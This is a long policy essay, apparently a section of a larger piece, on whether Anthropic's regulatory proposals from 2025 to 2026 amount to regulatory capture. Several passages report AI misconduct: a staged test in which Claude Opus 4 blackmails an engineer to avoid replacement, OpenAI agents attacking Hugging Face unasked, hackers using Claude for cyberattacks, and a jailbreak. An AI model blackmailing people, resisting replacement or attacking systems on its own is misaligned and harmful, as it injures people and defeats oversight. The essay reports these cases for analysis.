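The law also provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to the computing power that AI research needs. An established company that wanted to keep newcomers out would be unlikely to ask for this. But the provision takes effect only if the state funds it, so startups can't count on it.

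### Can the thresholds come down?

Critics suspect that legislators will expand a narrow law over time, which could end the exemption that protects startups. SB 53 provides some evidence for this prediction. The legislature wrote in the law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, although only the legislature can change them.

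Anthropic's own proposals are stronger evidence. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published in July, suggested a threshold of about $100 million in revenue, a fifth of the revenue threshold California adopted, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The company presented these figures as examples and invited startups to comment. When it endorsed SB 53, it called the bill's computing threshold "an acceptable starting point" and worried that some powerful models might fall below it.

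In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed lowering the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. A developer above that threshold would be covered if it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded lab with almost no revenue, the kind of newcomer that might one day challenge Anthropic.

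This gives Sacks's supporters a real example of a company asking for wider coverage after winning a narrow law. The wider coverage still doesn't reach ordinary startups. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, the illustrative $2 million would equal 0.2 percent of that spending. A developer below both financial thresholds would have no duties under Anthropic's 2026 plan, however large its model, whereas SB 53 gives it a few. But the plan also contains some heavier duties than SB 53, including outside evaluation, so the illustrative $2 million may understate its cost.

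### Do different state laws add up?

Supporters of preemption argue that even light laws become a burden when each state writes its own. The Carnegie Endowment, which had warned of such a patchwork, also thought the frontier bills might converge and make a common standard easier to reach.

The California and New York laws have mostly converged so far. *The new frontier*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the two states at first differed markedly over definitions, obligations and penalties. In March 2026, New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it into line with California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amended act caps penalties at $1 million per violation, as California does, and that enforcement won't begin until January 2027.

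Some differences remain between the California and New York laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York requires developers to register with the state and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York also exempts universities. A company can handle most of this by working to the shorter deadline and filing two reports, which is a nuisance but costs much less than running two safety programmes.

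Illinois is a better example for the critics because it requires outside audits, although KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes that only large frontier developers must have them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found in mid-2026 that states still disagreed on key definitions and on whom to cover. Critics of the patchwork of state laws therefore have evidence that the laws differ, but very little that the differences have cost anyone much. If the costs do mount, they will fall first on companies the size of Google and Anthropic.

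Startups are more exposed to state laws on the use of AI in areas such as hiring and health care. AEI's article on compliance costs warned that AI legislation could cost billions of dollars across the economy, but neither of its two test cases was a state law that Anthropic had backed. One was a set of California privacy rules, and the other was a federal rule from the agency that handles export controls.

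SB 53 includes two small provisions that make the rules more uniform. It overrides any rules that California's cities and counties have made since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting.

Anthropic has become harder to defend on this point. Its June 2026 framework says that Congress should leave state law alone unless it enacts rules at least as rigorous as the strongest in Anthropic's own plan, and that even then it should override as little state law as possible. Because these conditions are so demanding, Anthropic has to accept that the patchwork of state laws may last for years. One can still prefer a strong federal law to state laws, and state laws to a weak federal one, but the framework is much less accommodating than Amodei sounded in October 2025.

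### Open models and investors

Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and adapt the model. Many startups build on such models instead of paying for access to Claude or ChatGPT. If regulation made these developers more cautious, the startups could lose a cheap alternative to Anthropic's models, and the exemption wouldn't prevent that.

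SB 53 doesn't forbid anyone to release weights, and it doesn't appear to cover startups that adapt them. To be a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. A startup that downloads a huge model and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars uses far fewer. But Kilpatrick Townsend advised companies that "substantially modify" large models, or even partner with their developers, to treat the law as a priority, and National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) said that companies that merely deploy frontier models should find out whether it applies to them. Legal advice on this costs money, though far less than compliance, and law firms have an interest in recommending it.

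The original developer must report critical safety incidents involving its model, yet it can't monitor copies running on other people's computers. The law eases this problem by starting the 15-day reporting period only when the developer discovers the incident, but a cautious company might still keep its weights private. There seems to be no known case of a company doing so because of SB 53.

The argument about investors is also speculative. A venture capitalist who funds a young AI lab is betting that it will become huge, and the law's full duties apply to huge labs. The investor might also fear that the rules will be stricter by then. But investors have kept putting money into companies that the law already covers. Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. This is weak evidence about a lab with twenty employees, which has less money for lawyers and less influence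 over the next law. Comparing states wouldn't easily test the claim either, because California's law isn't limited to models developed or operated there, and a lab can't escape it just by moving to Texas.

### Startups as customers

Amodei replied that startups are Anthropic's customers. That gives the company a good reason not to want laws that put them out of business, and SB 53 affects very few of them. But his argument doesn't apply to the few startups that train their own frontier models.

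Other startups are both customers and competitors of Anthropic, which sells its own coding and security tools and markets Claude directly to law firms and banks. A startup that builds a legal assistant on Claude pays Anthropic for the model while competing with it for law firms. Anthropic might well want fewer such rivals, but SB 53 would do little to hurt them because it gives them no duties. Anthropic already has much more direct ways to hurt them, such as charging more for Claude or restricting their access to it.

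The customer argument is also incomplete because, in Salop and Scheffman's model, customers pay higher prices when a firm succeeds in raising its rivals' costs. Anthropic could value its startup customers and still profit if they had fewer suppliers to choose from. For that to happen, a law would have to weaken OpenAI, Google or the developers of open models, and SB 53 costs them too little to do that.

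## Did Anthropic want AI models to need government permission?

Sacks repeated his accusation on the All-In podcast on 27 March 2026, after leaving his post as AI czar and becoming co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. MRC Free Speech America quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". Under the system he described, companies would need government permission to release a new model or to sell GPUs, the processors that AI runs on, anywhere in the world. Sacks called this excessively heavy-handed. He accepted that Anthropic might be motivated by ideology rather than a wish to keep out future competitors. He still considered it regulatory capture because, he said, such a system "plays into the hands of the big companies" and protects them from newcomers.

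This version is easier to test because it names a particular kind of rule, but it is weaker as an accusation of capture. In October Sacks had alleged a strategy based on fear-mongering, which implies a motive. Now he said that the motive didn't matter, and that a rule is capture if it ends up favouring big companies. That is the loosest sense of the term, and it would also cover the drug-testing rules in Peltzman's example.

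### What Anthropic had asked for by March 2026

In 2025, Anthropic called for AI developers to disclose information about their models. SB 53, the only state bill it had endorsed when Sacks first accused it, gives no official the power to block a model's release. One of Anthropic's suggestions for building on the bill was to have developers give more detail about their tests and safeguards, which would expand disclosure without requiring government approval.

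In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued for limited rules until it was clear whether the evidence justified stronger ones. He warned that regulations often backfire and that they coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right. He also thought there was a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be justified, if stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger appeared. Two months later, Sacks described this stronger action as something Anthropic already wanted.

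An older statement fits Sacks's description better. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that powerful new models should have to pass safety tests before companies could release them, and he compared such models to cars and airplanes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still cited that testimony as an example of the "well-considered regulation" he had advocated. So Sacks could reasonably suspect that Anthropic wanted more in 2025 than it was asking for, and he was wrong only about what it was asking for at the time.

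The word "permission" is much more accurate for chips. Sellers need a licence from the Commerce Department to export controlled chips, and Anthropic wanted the controls to be strict. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told senators that access to advanced chips was the most important factor the United States could control in its competition with China. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that manufacturers probably made about a hundred times as many. He asked the administration not to let China buy H200-class chips, which are close in performance to the newer Blackwell chips it had already barred from sale there.

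"Anywhere in the world" was an exaggeration if Sacks meant this testimony, which was about China. Chhabra praised the administration's plan to spread American AI technology to other countries. But in April 2025 Anthropic had supported the Biden-era diffusion rule, which required licences for large chip sales to most of the world, so Sacks's claim had some basis.

It is harder to see how chip export licences would protect Anthropic from competitors. An American startup needs no licence to buy chips at home, and may find them easier to get if fewer go abroad. Export limits could still hurt the startup indirectly, because some Chinese developers who need the chips release models that anyone can download and build on. The administration also ran its own licensing system for chip exports and had kept Blackwell chips from China, so it and Anthropic disagreed about how strict the system should be.

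### The proposals of June to November 2026

Amodei's position on models changed in June. He published three more essays that year: *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. The table compares them with what came before.

| Date | Main proposal | Could the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Publish safety plans and test results, report incidents | No |
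| January 2026 | Limited rules until the evidence supports stronger ones | No |
| June 2026 | Compulsory outside testing for four kinds of risk | Yes |
| September 2026 | Evaluators working inside each company, then coordination on pace among companies and among governments | The three steps add no such power; evaluators would check and report |
| November 2026 | A law requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limiting how fast AI may build its own successors | Possibly, depending on what happens when a model fails |

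The June essay matters most for Sacks's claim. Amodei wrote that regulators should treat frontier models like airplanes and that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if it didn't meet high safety standards. He named the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, as the agency to imitate. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan can't block a model, and calls this a sharply different answer.

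How much permission a developer would need depends on the framework that Anthropic published with the essay. The developer would test its models for their potential to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, to escape human control, or to automate research in ways that make those dangers worse. It would publish the results and engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of its risk report. Under the enforcement model Anthropic sketched, a government agency could then step in if:

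- the developer hadn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the model's safeguards in place.

The agency could seek a fine or ban the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could make the developer restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggested several limits on this power. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy, for example, and it couldn't act on its own opinion of how dangerous a model was. Anthropic described these as possible approaches and said policymakers could start with something lighter.

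An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified it. Under this framework, a developer could release a model without approval, and would lose that freedom only after a problem with its paperwork, its evaluation or the model. This is closer to restaurant inspection, so Amodei's comparison with aircraft certification made his proposal sound stricter than its text. The framework would still let the government stop releases, a power Anthropic hadn't asked for in 2025, so Sacks's description was broadly fair from June onwards.

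His claim about moats is more doubtful. The framework's revenue and spending thresholds exempt ordinary startups, and any developer that crosses them can afford an evaluator. But the agency would review these criteria every year, and Anthropic suggested that it might eventually make more sense to base the threshold on what a model can do than on what it cost to train. A small company with an efficient and dangerous model could then fall under the rules. There may be good safety reasons for that, but it would remove the exemption for small companies that Anthropic's defenders rely on in their argument.

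The burden could also easily fall harder on developers who release their models' weights, such as Meta, than on Anthropic. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it later if an agency tells it to, but nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. An agency would therefore have to block those models before release for the block to be of much use.

In the autumn, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who complained that the bill would override significant parts of state law and set "an enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a model. thezvi thought the bill was stronger than the leading bill in Congress in some ways and weaker in others. If Calvin read the draft correctly, Anthropic was proposing a weaker government power to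 block models than Amodei had called for in June. That is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also counts against the theory that the company wanted a strict permission system to keep competitors out.

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, had a similar complaint about the November proposals. The big labs already test their models and let outsiders test them, he wrote, and Amodei still needed to explain what would give compulsory testing any teeth.

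### "A DMV for AI"

The August exchange began when Gavin Baker, an investor, said on the All-In podcast that several people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast, repeated his charge of regulatory capture, and Amodei answered with a long post on X. Kahn reports that Amodei said the company tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed down frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Amodei also said that whether regulation leads to capture depends on what the regulation consists of.

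Sacks replied that any agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor vehicle departments where Americans wait in line to renew their driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for tests and approval. He also said the rules would handicap the United States because China wouldn't adopt them. "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute," he wrote, and "we believe it is too powerful to centralize."

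The strongest part of this argument is the concern about a queue, because a model can fall behind its competitors within months. Anthropic's framework doesn't make developers wait for approval, but it lets the agency object if an evaluator had too little time, and Anthropic conceded that a mature set of independent evaluators "does not yet exist". If every large developer needs an evaluator and only a few are qualified, a queue could form even though the law doesn't require one. Anthropic wanted government money and pooled industry funding to create more evaluators, which might eventually shorten the wait.

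Kahn disagreed with Sacks. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though all of them have to follow food safety and labour rules that large chains can afford more easily. He also noted that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Neither point fully answers Sacks, because restaurants don't wait months for a health inspector to approve a new menu, and a labelling rule burdens a developer much less than a ban on releasing its best model.

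The line about centralising AI misdescribes what Amodei had written. In June he said AI would become so capable that it couldn't safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and that both needed checks. In August he said he wanted rules that left room for open-weights models while dealing with their specific risks. He did accept that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running the models takes so much computing power. He and Sacks both said they feared concentration, but Sacks thought a regulator would make it worse.

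### Could the leading labs simply slow down?

In September Amodei proposed that the industry slow its pace, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. His three steps were to embed outside evaluators in each company with employee-like access, to have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

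Sacks answered on 13 September in a post quoted by Townhall (2026). "You guys are the frontier," he told Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He said their two companies had a duopoly, so they could slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and he would support it. He said they should stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission, a suspension of antitrust law, or an approval process that "supersedes product liability". If they made their preferred regulations a condition of slowing down, he wrote, it would look like blackmail, and everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

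He was right that a company can slow down by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic had both already done some of this. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Kahn. By November, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators and running a 14-day version of its proposed speed limit internally. thezvi thought the evaluators hadn't received the full employee-like access that both companies had promised, partly because the companies had intellectual property to protect.

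But a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a competitor. Amodei wanted everyone to slow together so that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic could fairly point to that phrase, because in it Amodei admits that the plan would protect the leaders' position. The phrase also explains why he thought voluntary restraint wasn't enough. He added in his November essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, thezvi reports.

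Sacks's own advice to the two companies raises the antitrust problem he dismissed. He told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". An agreement between the two leading firms to hold back their products is the kind of deal that American antitrust law treats most strictly, whatever their reasons. Amodei had said that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Even Erick Erickson, in a Townhall column siding with Sacks, wrote that a conversation between competitors about how fast to move would otherwise be a problem under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law.

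Sacks was still right to be wary. Firms in a cartel profit by restricting what they sell, and government approval makes the arrangement more durable. That is close to price-fixing, which is on Stigler's list of what industries want from the state. How much it would help Anthropic depends on who has to obey, because competitors would catch up if only the leaders slowed down, while a law that slowed everyone would preserve the leaders' advantage. Sacks objected to using evaluators "to police competitors who aren't even at the frontier", and Anthropic's June thresholds would cover large developers well behind it. But a model can be dangerous without being the best available.

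Sacks also attacked METR, the non-profit Amodei had named as an example of a suitable evaluator, as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR doesn't seem to have responded publicly. Erickson's column tried to detail these ties. It documents that two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, fund AI safety groups, but not that either man's money influenced METR's findings. METR had just investigated the Hugging Face attack, so it had recent experience of the work Amodei wanted evaluators to do.

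Anthropic's own June framework offers the best answer to this complaint. It would require evaluators to disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment links. A government agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, so that no company chose its own. If METR has the connections Sacks described, it would have to disclose them. In the first stage of Amodei's September plan, however, Anthropic was choosing its own evaluators.

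### Audits and liability

Erickson also writes that audits have a fixed cost, while liability grows with what a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic more. Erickson implies that this is why Anthropic prefers audits, and notes that Amodei's September essay doesn't mention product liability.

The distinction between the two kinds of cost is sound, but the column gets the thresholds backwards. According to the column, if Congress based an approval process on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not." In everything Anthropic has proposed, the duties begin at the threshold, so a startup below it would not have to pay for an audit.

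Anthropic also wanted audits to add to companies' legal liability, not replace it. Its June framework, published three months before the column, says that complying with federal law shouldn't give a company immunity from liability under state law, or even a presumption against it. The framework would also preserve people's right to sue under state statutes and common law. In a November passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei wrote that regulation "should not weaken" existing liability and that companies should answer for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Anthropic also reportedly opposed an Illinois bill, backed by OpenAI, that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes.

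Sacks thought liability already gave the labs enough reason to be careful. A damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge claims, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. This is a good argument for ordinary harms, but a weaker one for the disasters that Amodei worries about, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. A young company with few assets has the least to lose in court, so liability alone gives the least reason for caution to the developers that Sacks most wants to protect. Amodei thought neither liability nor regulation was enough without the other.

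### The administration's own turn to testing

A week before Sacks's podcast remark, the White House published a four-page outline for a federal AI law. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, thezvi objected that it would override state laws on frontier models and replace them with almost nothing, not even a transparency requirement. At that point, the administration and Anthropic held very different positions.

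The administration moved closer to requiring permission after Anthropic gave a small number of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding ways to break into software. Platformer reported that by May officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release, much like the Biden policy that Trump had revoked. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to about 120. Officials were now telling a developer who could have its model, and Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting roughly that kind of government control.

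An executive order on 2 June relied mainly on voluntary reviews, but the same month the administration barred Anthropic from exporting Mythos and another new model, Fable 5, on national security grounds. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* contrasts the two policies and says the ban may not have been legal. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), the government cited a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and said that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Both models were still offline in late June, though the restriction was temporary.

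Anthropic was objecting to a government block in the same month that Amodei proposed one. The two positions are compatible, because his version would rely on published evaluations and let the developer challenge the decision quickly in court. But the episode shows that a company asking for such a system risks having it run by officials who dislike the company. Anthropic had more reason to fear this than any of its competitors, unless it was counting on a friendlier administration later.

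Reason was suspicious of both sides. It cited Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 admission that a company as large as Facebook can follow new rules more easily than a small startup can, and predicted that AI rules would also favour already successful firms. It said Meta was the only major American developer that hadn't agreed to share its models with the government for review.

On 29 September, sixteen days after Sacks told Anthropic to stop demanding outside evaluators, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, the signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the accord is voluntary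 and cannot be enforced in court. Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

The Accord is voluntary, so it doesn't directly contradict Sacks, who objected to compulsory rules. It also doesn't let the government block a model. But the Accord makes it harder to treat a request for outside auditing as a sign of regulatory capture, because the president has now made the same request, and Meta and xAI have accepted it.

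Congress may go further. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June, now called the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and take control in January 2027. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that the administration, which still says it wants a light touch, could veto any bill.

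### Can proposals from 2026 prove a strategy in 2025?

The best evidence for Sacks's claim is something Amodei wrote in June 2026. He said that transparency laws, export controls and data collection, on which Anthropic had concentrated, "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." It sounds as if Anthropic had asked for what it could get and meant to ask for more later. Amodei's 2023 testimony also supports this reading, as does Clark's remark in October 2025 that a crisis would give policymakers cover for "more ambitious things". In July 2026 Anthropic's head of state government relations told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were no longer sufficient for the most powerful systems, less than a year after the company had endorsed a law based on them.

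Amodei gave a second explanation in the same essay. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He said Anthropic had learned this from its voluntary safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements could direct nearly all the effort to things that mattered little. On this account, transparency was the right policy until Mythos changed the evidence. That is slightly too simple, because he had recommended tests before release as early as July 2023. But he had said publicly in January 2026, before he could cite Mythos, that stronger evidence would justify stronger rules. The administration's change of policy in May also suggests that the evidence had changed, since its officials had no wish to prove Anthropic right.

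Both explanations are probably partly true. Anthropic seems to have expected for years that governments would need the power to stop dangerous models, and to have asked for less while that was politically impossible. Sacks was therefore right about where the company was heading, and earlier than most people. But this strategy is far from regulatory capture. A clean-air campaigner might also support a weak law this year and a strict one next year. To show capture, Sacks would need evidence that Anthropic wanted the later rules because they would hurt its competitors, and the change in its demands doesn't show that.

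## Were Anthropic's warnings sincere, and were its accusers disinterested?

Anthropic's leaders could have believed their own warnings and still wanted harmful rules, or wanted useful rules out of greed. Likewise, its critics could profit from weak regulation and still be right that strong regulation would do more harm than good. Motive still matters here because Sacks made it part of the accusation. "Fear-mongering" implies that Anthropic knew it was frightening people more than the evidence warranted, or didn't care whether it was.

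### Before there was a company

Amodei was worrying about AI accidents in print five years before Anthropic existed. In June 2016, when he worked at Google, he and Chris Olah, another future founder of Anthropic, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four co-authors, who were listed after them. The paper is about harmful behaviour that a system's designers didn't intend. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might switch off its own vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. The paper sorts such failures into five research problems and suggests experiments on each.

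Six months later Amodei and Clark published their post on the boat-racing agent that crashed in circles to collect points. Clark recalls Amodei saying of the boat at the time, "It explains the safety problem." Clark is a friend recalling this nine years later, but the 2016 post makes the same argument. OpenAI was then a non-profit with no product for either man to protect from competitors. They did have a much smaller interest, since their careers were in a young field that would grow if people took the problem seriously.

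The founders' tone also changed. Amodei and his co-authors wrote in 2016 that researchers could usefully discuss accidents without bringing in extreme scenarios about superintelligence. By 2025 Clark was likening AI systems to creatures in the dark. AI had improved enormously in between, which could explain the change. The 2016 papers show that the founders' concern was old, but not that every later statement of it was measured.

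An episode from 2019 is harder to classify. OpenAI, where Amodei and Clark both still worked, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei and Clark were therefore sounding alarms before they founded Anthropic, and at least one of those alarms was premature, as one would expect from people who honestly overestimate danger.

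### What Anthropic gave up

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by Chinese parents, wherever they operated. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic was then earning at a rate of several billion a year, so it was giving up perhaps a few percent. But the ban also helped Anthropic commercially, because it made it harder for Chinese-controlled companies to use Claude's answers to train competing models, a risk Anthropic itself described.

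Anthropic also put government business at risk when it refused to let contractors use Claude for domestic surveillance. Amodei told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that agreeing with officials about everything "could benefit us in business in some way", but that this wasn't what the company was about. In 2025, however, it didn't have much to lose. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, which a year came to about 1 percent of the nearly $10 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic expected to reach by the end of 2025. A company can more easily keep some principles when they put so little revenue at risk, especially if customers and job applicants admire it for having them.

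TechCrunch argued in October 2025 that a sophisticated capture strategy probably wouldn't involve making an enemy of the federal government. This is a good objection to Sacks's word "sophisticated", but a weaker one to the rest of what he said, because he was describing a campaign in the states, and a company doesn't need White House support to get a law passed in California. The argument also works only if Anthropic foresaw the quarrel. It may not have, since Clark called the attack "perplexing", and a cynical plan that had gone wrong would have produced the same hostility.

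A more recent decision probably cost Anthropic more. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that takes Sacks's side, reports that Amodei, in his essay of 30 November 2026, disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model because of security and alignment concerns. The best model on the market changes every few months, so six weeks is a real loss. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the reason, but investors usually dislike hearing that a product is late.

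Anthropic has acted against its commercial interest several times, but not consistently. In the summer of 2025, WIRED published a message in which Amodei told employees why he was reluctantly seeking money from Persian Gulf states. He wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever profit from our success". The message suggests that he had real scruples and was setting one aside because the company needed capital. Most of the sacrifices whose cost outsiders can estimate were also small for a company of Anthropic's size.

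### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic's reputation for caution is worth a lot of money. Kahn reports that many business customers think Claude is harder than its competitors to trick into giving dangerous instructions, leaking company secrets or producing hate speech. An executive at the software company Salesforce told him that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. Independent tests supported that view. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic was earning $3.1 billion from selling other companies direct access to its models, slightly more than OpenAI's $2.9 billion.

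Amodei told Kahn that the founders had no idea how the company would make money when they started it, and only later found "synergies" between safety research and what businesses wanted. A founder would naturally prefer that version, but it fits the dates, since the safety research came first.

These customers, however, are paying for something fairly ordinary. A bank wants a model that follows instructions and keeps secrets, whether or not anyone has warned of human extinction. Kate Jensen, who ran Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers choose Claude because they trust it to work. The commercial value of safety therefore explains why Anthropic tests its models carefully and publicizes the tests, but it explains much less well why the company's leaders make frightening predictions about society.

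Those predictions may even be bad for business. On the All-In podcast in August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for feeding the public's dislike of AI, which had stirred up opposition to new data centres (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic needs data centres too, and in November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan to build them in Texas and New York. Thompson (2026), in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a net favourability of minus 20, lower than any politician in the survey or Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

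Baker and Sacks were on the same side, but their complaints are in tension. If fear of AI makes it harder for the whole industry to build, it makes it harder for Anthropic too, so the scheme Sacks described would have to protect Anthropic from competitors enough to outweigh that harm. The laws Anthropic had backed by then gave it very little protection.

### Sensational versions of real concerns

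Sacks made a more careful argument in May 2025 than in his famous October post. On All-In he said that the loss of control over a superintelligence and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were hyping them beyond any evidence. He accused Anthropic of "trying to grab headlines by making the most sensationalist version" of such concerns, as Freedom Bunker quotes him, and suspected an agenda behind it. This argument is easier to defend than the October version because it could be true even if the dangers are real, and it can be checked against particular warnings.

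One was Amodei's forecast about jobs. Sacks described it as a claim about "something like 50% of white collar jobs", which exaggerated it, because Amodei was talking about entry-level ones. The prediction was still startling, especially as Amodei added that unemployment could reach 20 percent. He offered this as his own judgement in a press interview, without a study behind it.

When Thompson asked Clark in March 2026 whether he agreed with the forecast, Clark said he didn't, because society could choose a different outcome and because big changes in employment usually take a long time to work through an economy. Founders running a marketing campaign would be unlikely to publicly reject each other's main claims. By then, though, the forecast had become unpopular, so Clark also had a reason to back away from it.

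Thompson put the suspicion to Clark with a good analogy. Henry Ford could have accurately predicted that cars would kill hundreds of thousands of Americans each decade, but he didn't advertise the Model T that way. Clark answered that the technology industry had lost the public's trust by promising that social media would bring only good, and that it would be negligent to stay silent about how AI could go wrong. Sacks would presumably say that Ford wasn't asking for a law to slow down his competitors. But the jobs forecast is a poor argument for such a law, since SB 53 deals with catastrophes, not unemployment. It works better as a boast to employers and investors that Claude may soon do the work of junior staff.

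Speakers on All-In also pointed out that Anthropic's warnings coincided with its fundraising. But Anthropic was nearly always looking for money, so almost anything it said would have coincided with fundraising, and the timing is weak evidence of the warnings' purpose. The company finished raising $13 billion in August 2025, and by December the press was reporting that it might be raising its third round in 18 months.

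The other alarming story of May 2025 was the blackmail test, which Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails showing that it was about to be replaced by another AI and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs. The testers had deliberately left it little choice but blackmail or accepting replacement. When it had more options, it usually tried milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

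Many headlines didn't mention that the scenario was staged, and readers could easily think that Claude had blackmailed someone. Anthropic had described the set-up in the model's system card, so the fault lies partly with the press. In June the company repeated the experiment with 16 models from several developers and found that most would resort to blackmail at least some of the time, though it said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The test showed that these models could choose a harmful means to an end without anyone suggesting it, but it showed very little about how often they would do so outside a laboratory. Sacks's word "sensationalist" fits much of the coverage, but Anthropic was publishing embarrassing facts about a product it had just put on sale, along with the test conditions readers needed to interpret them.

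The third dispute came after Sacks's October post. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded by calling urgently for regulation. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," and said they were scaring everyone with "dubious studies" so that regulation would wipe out open-source models.

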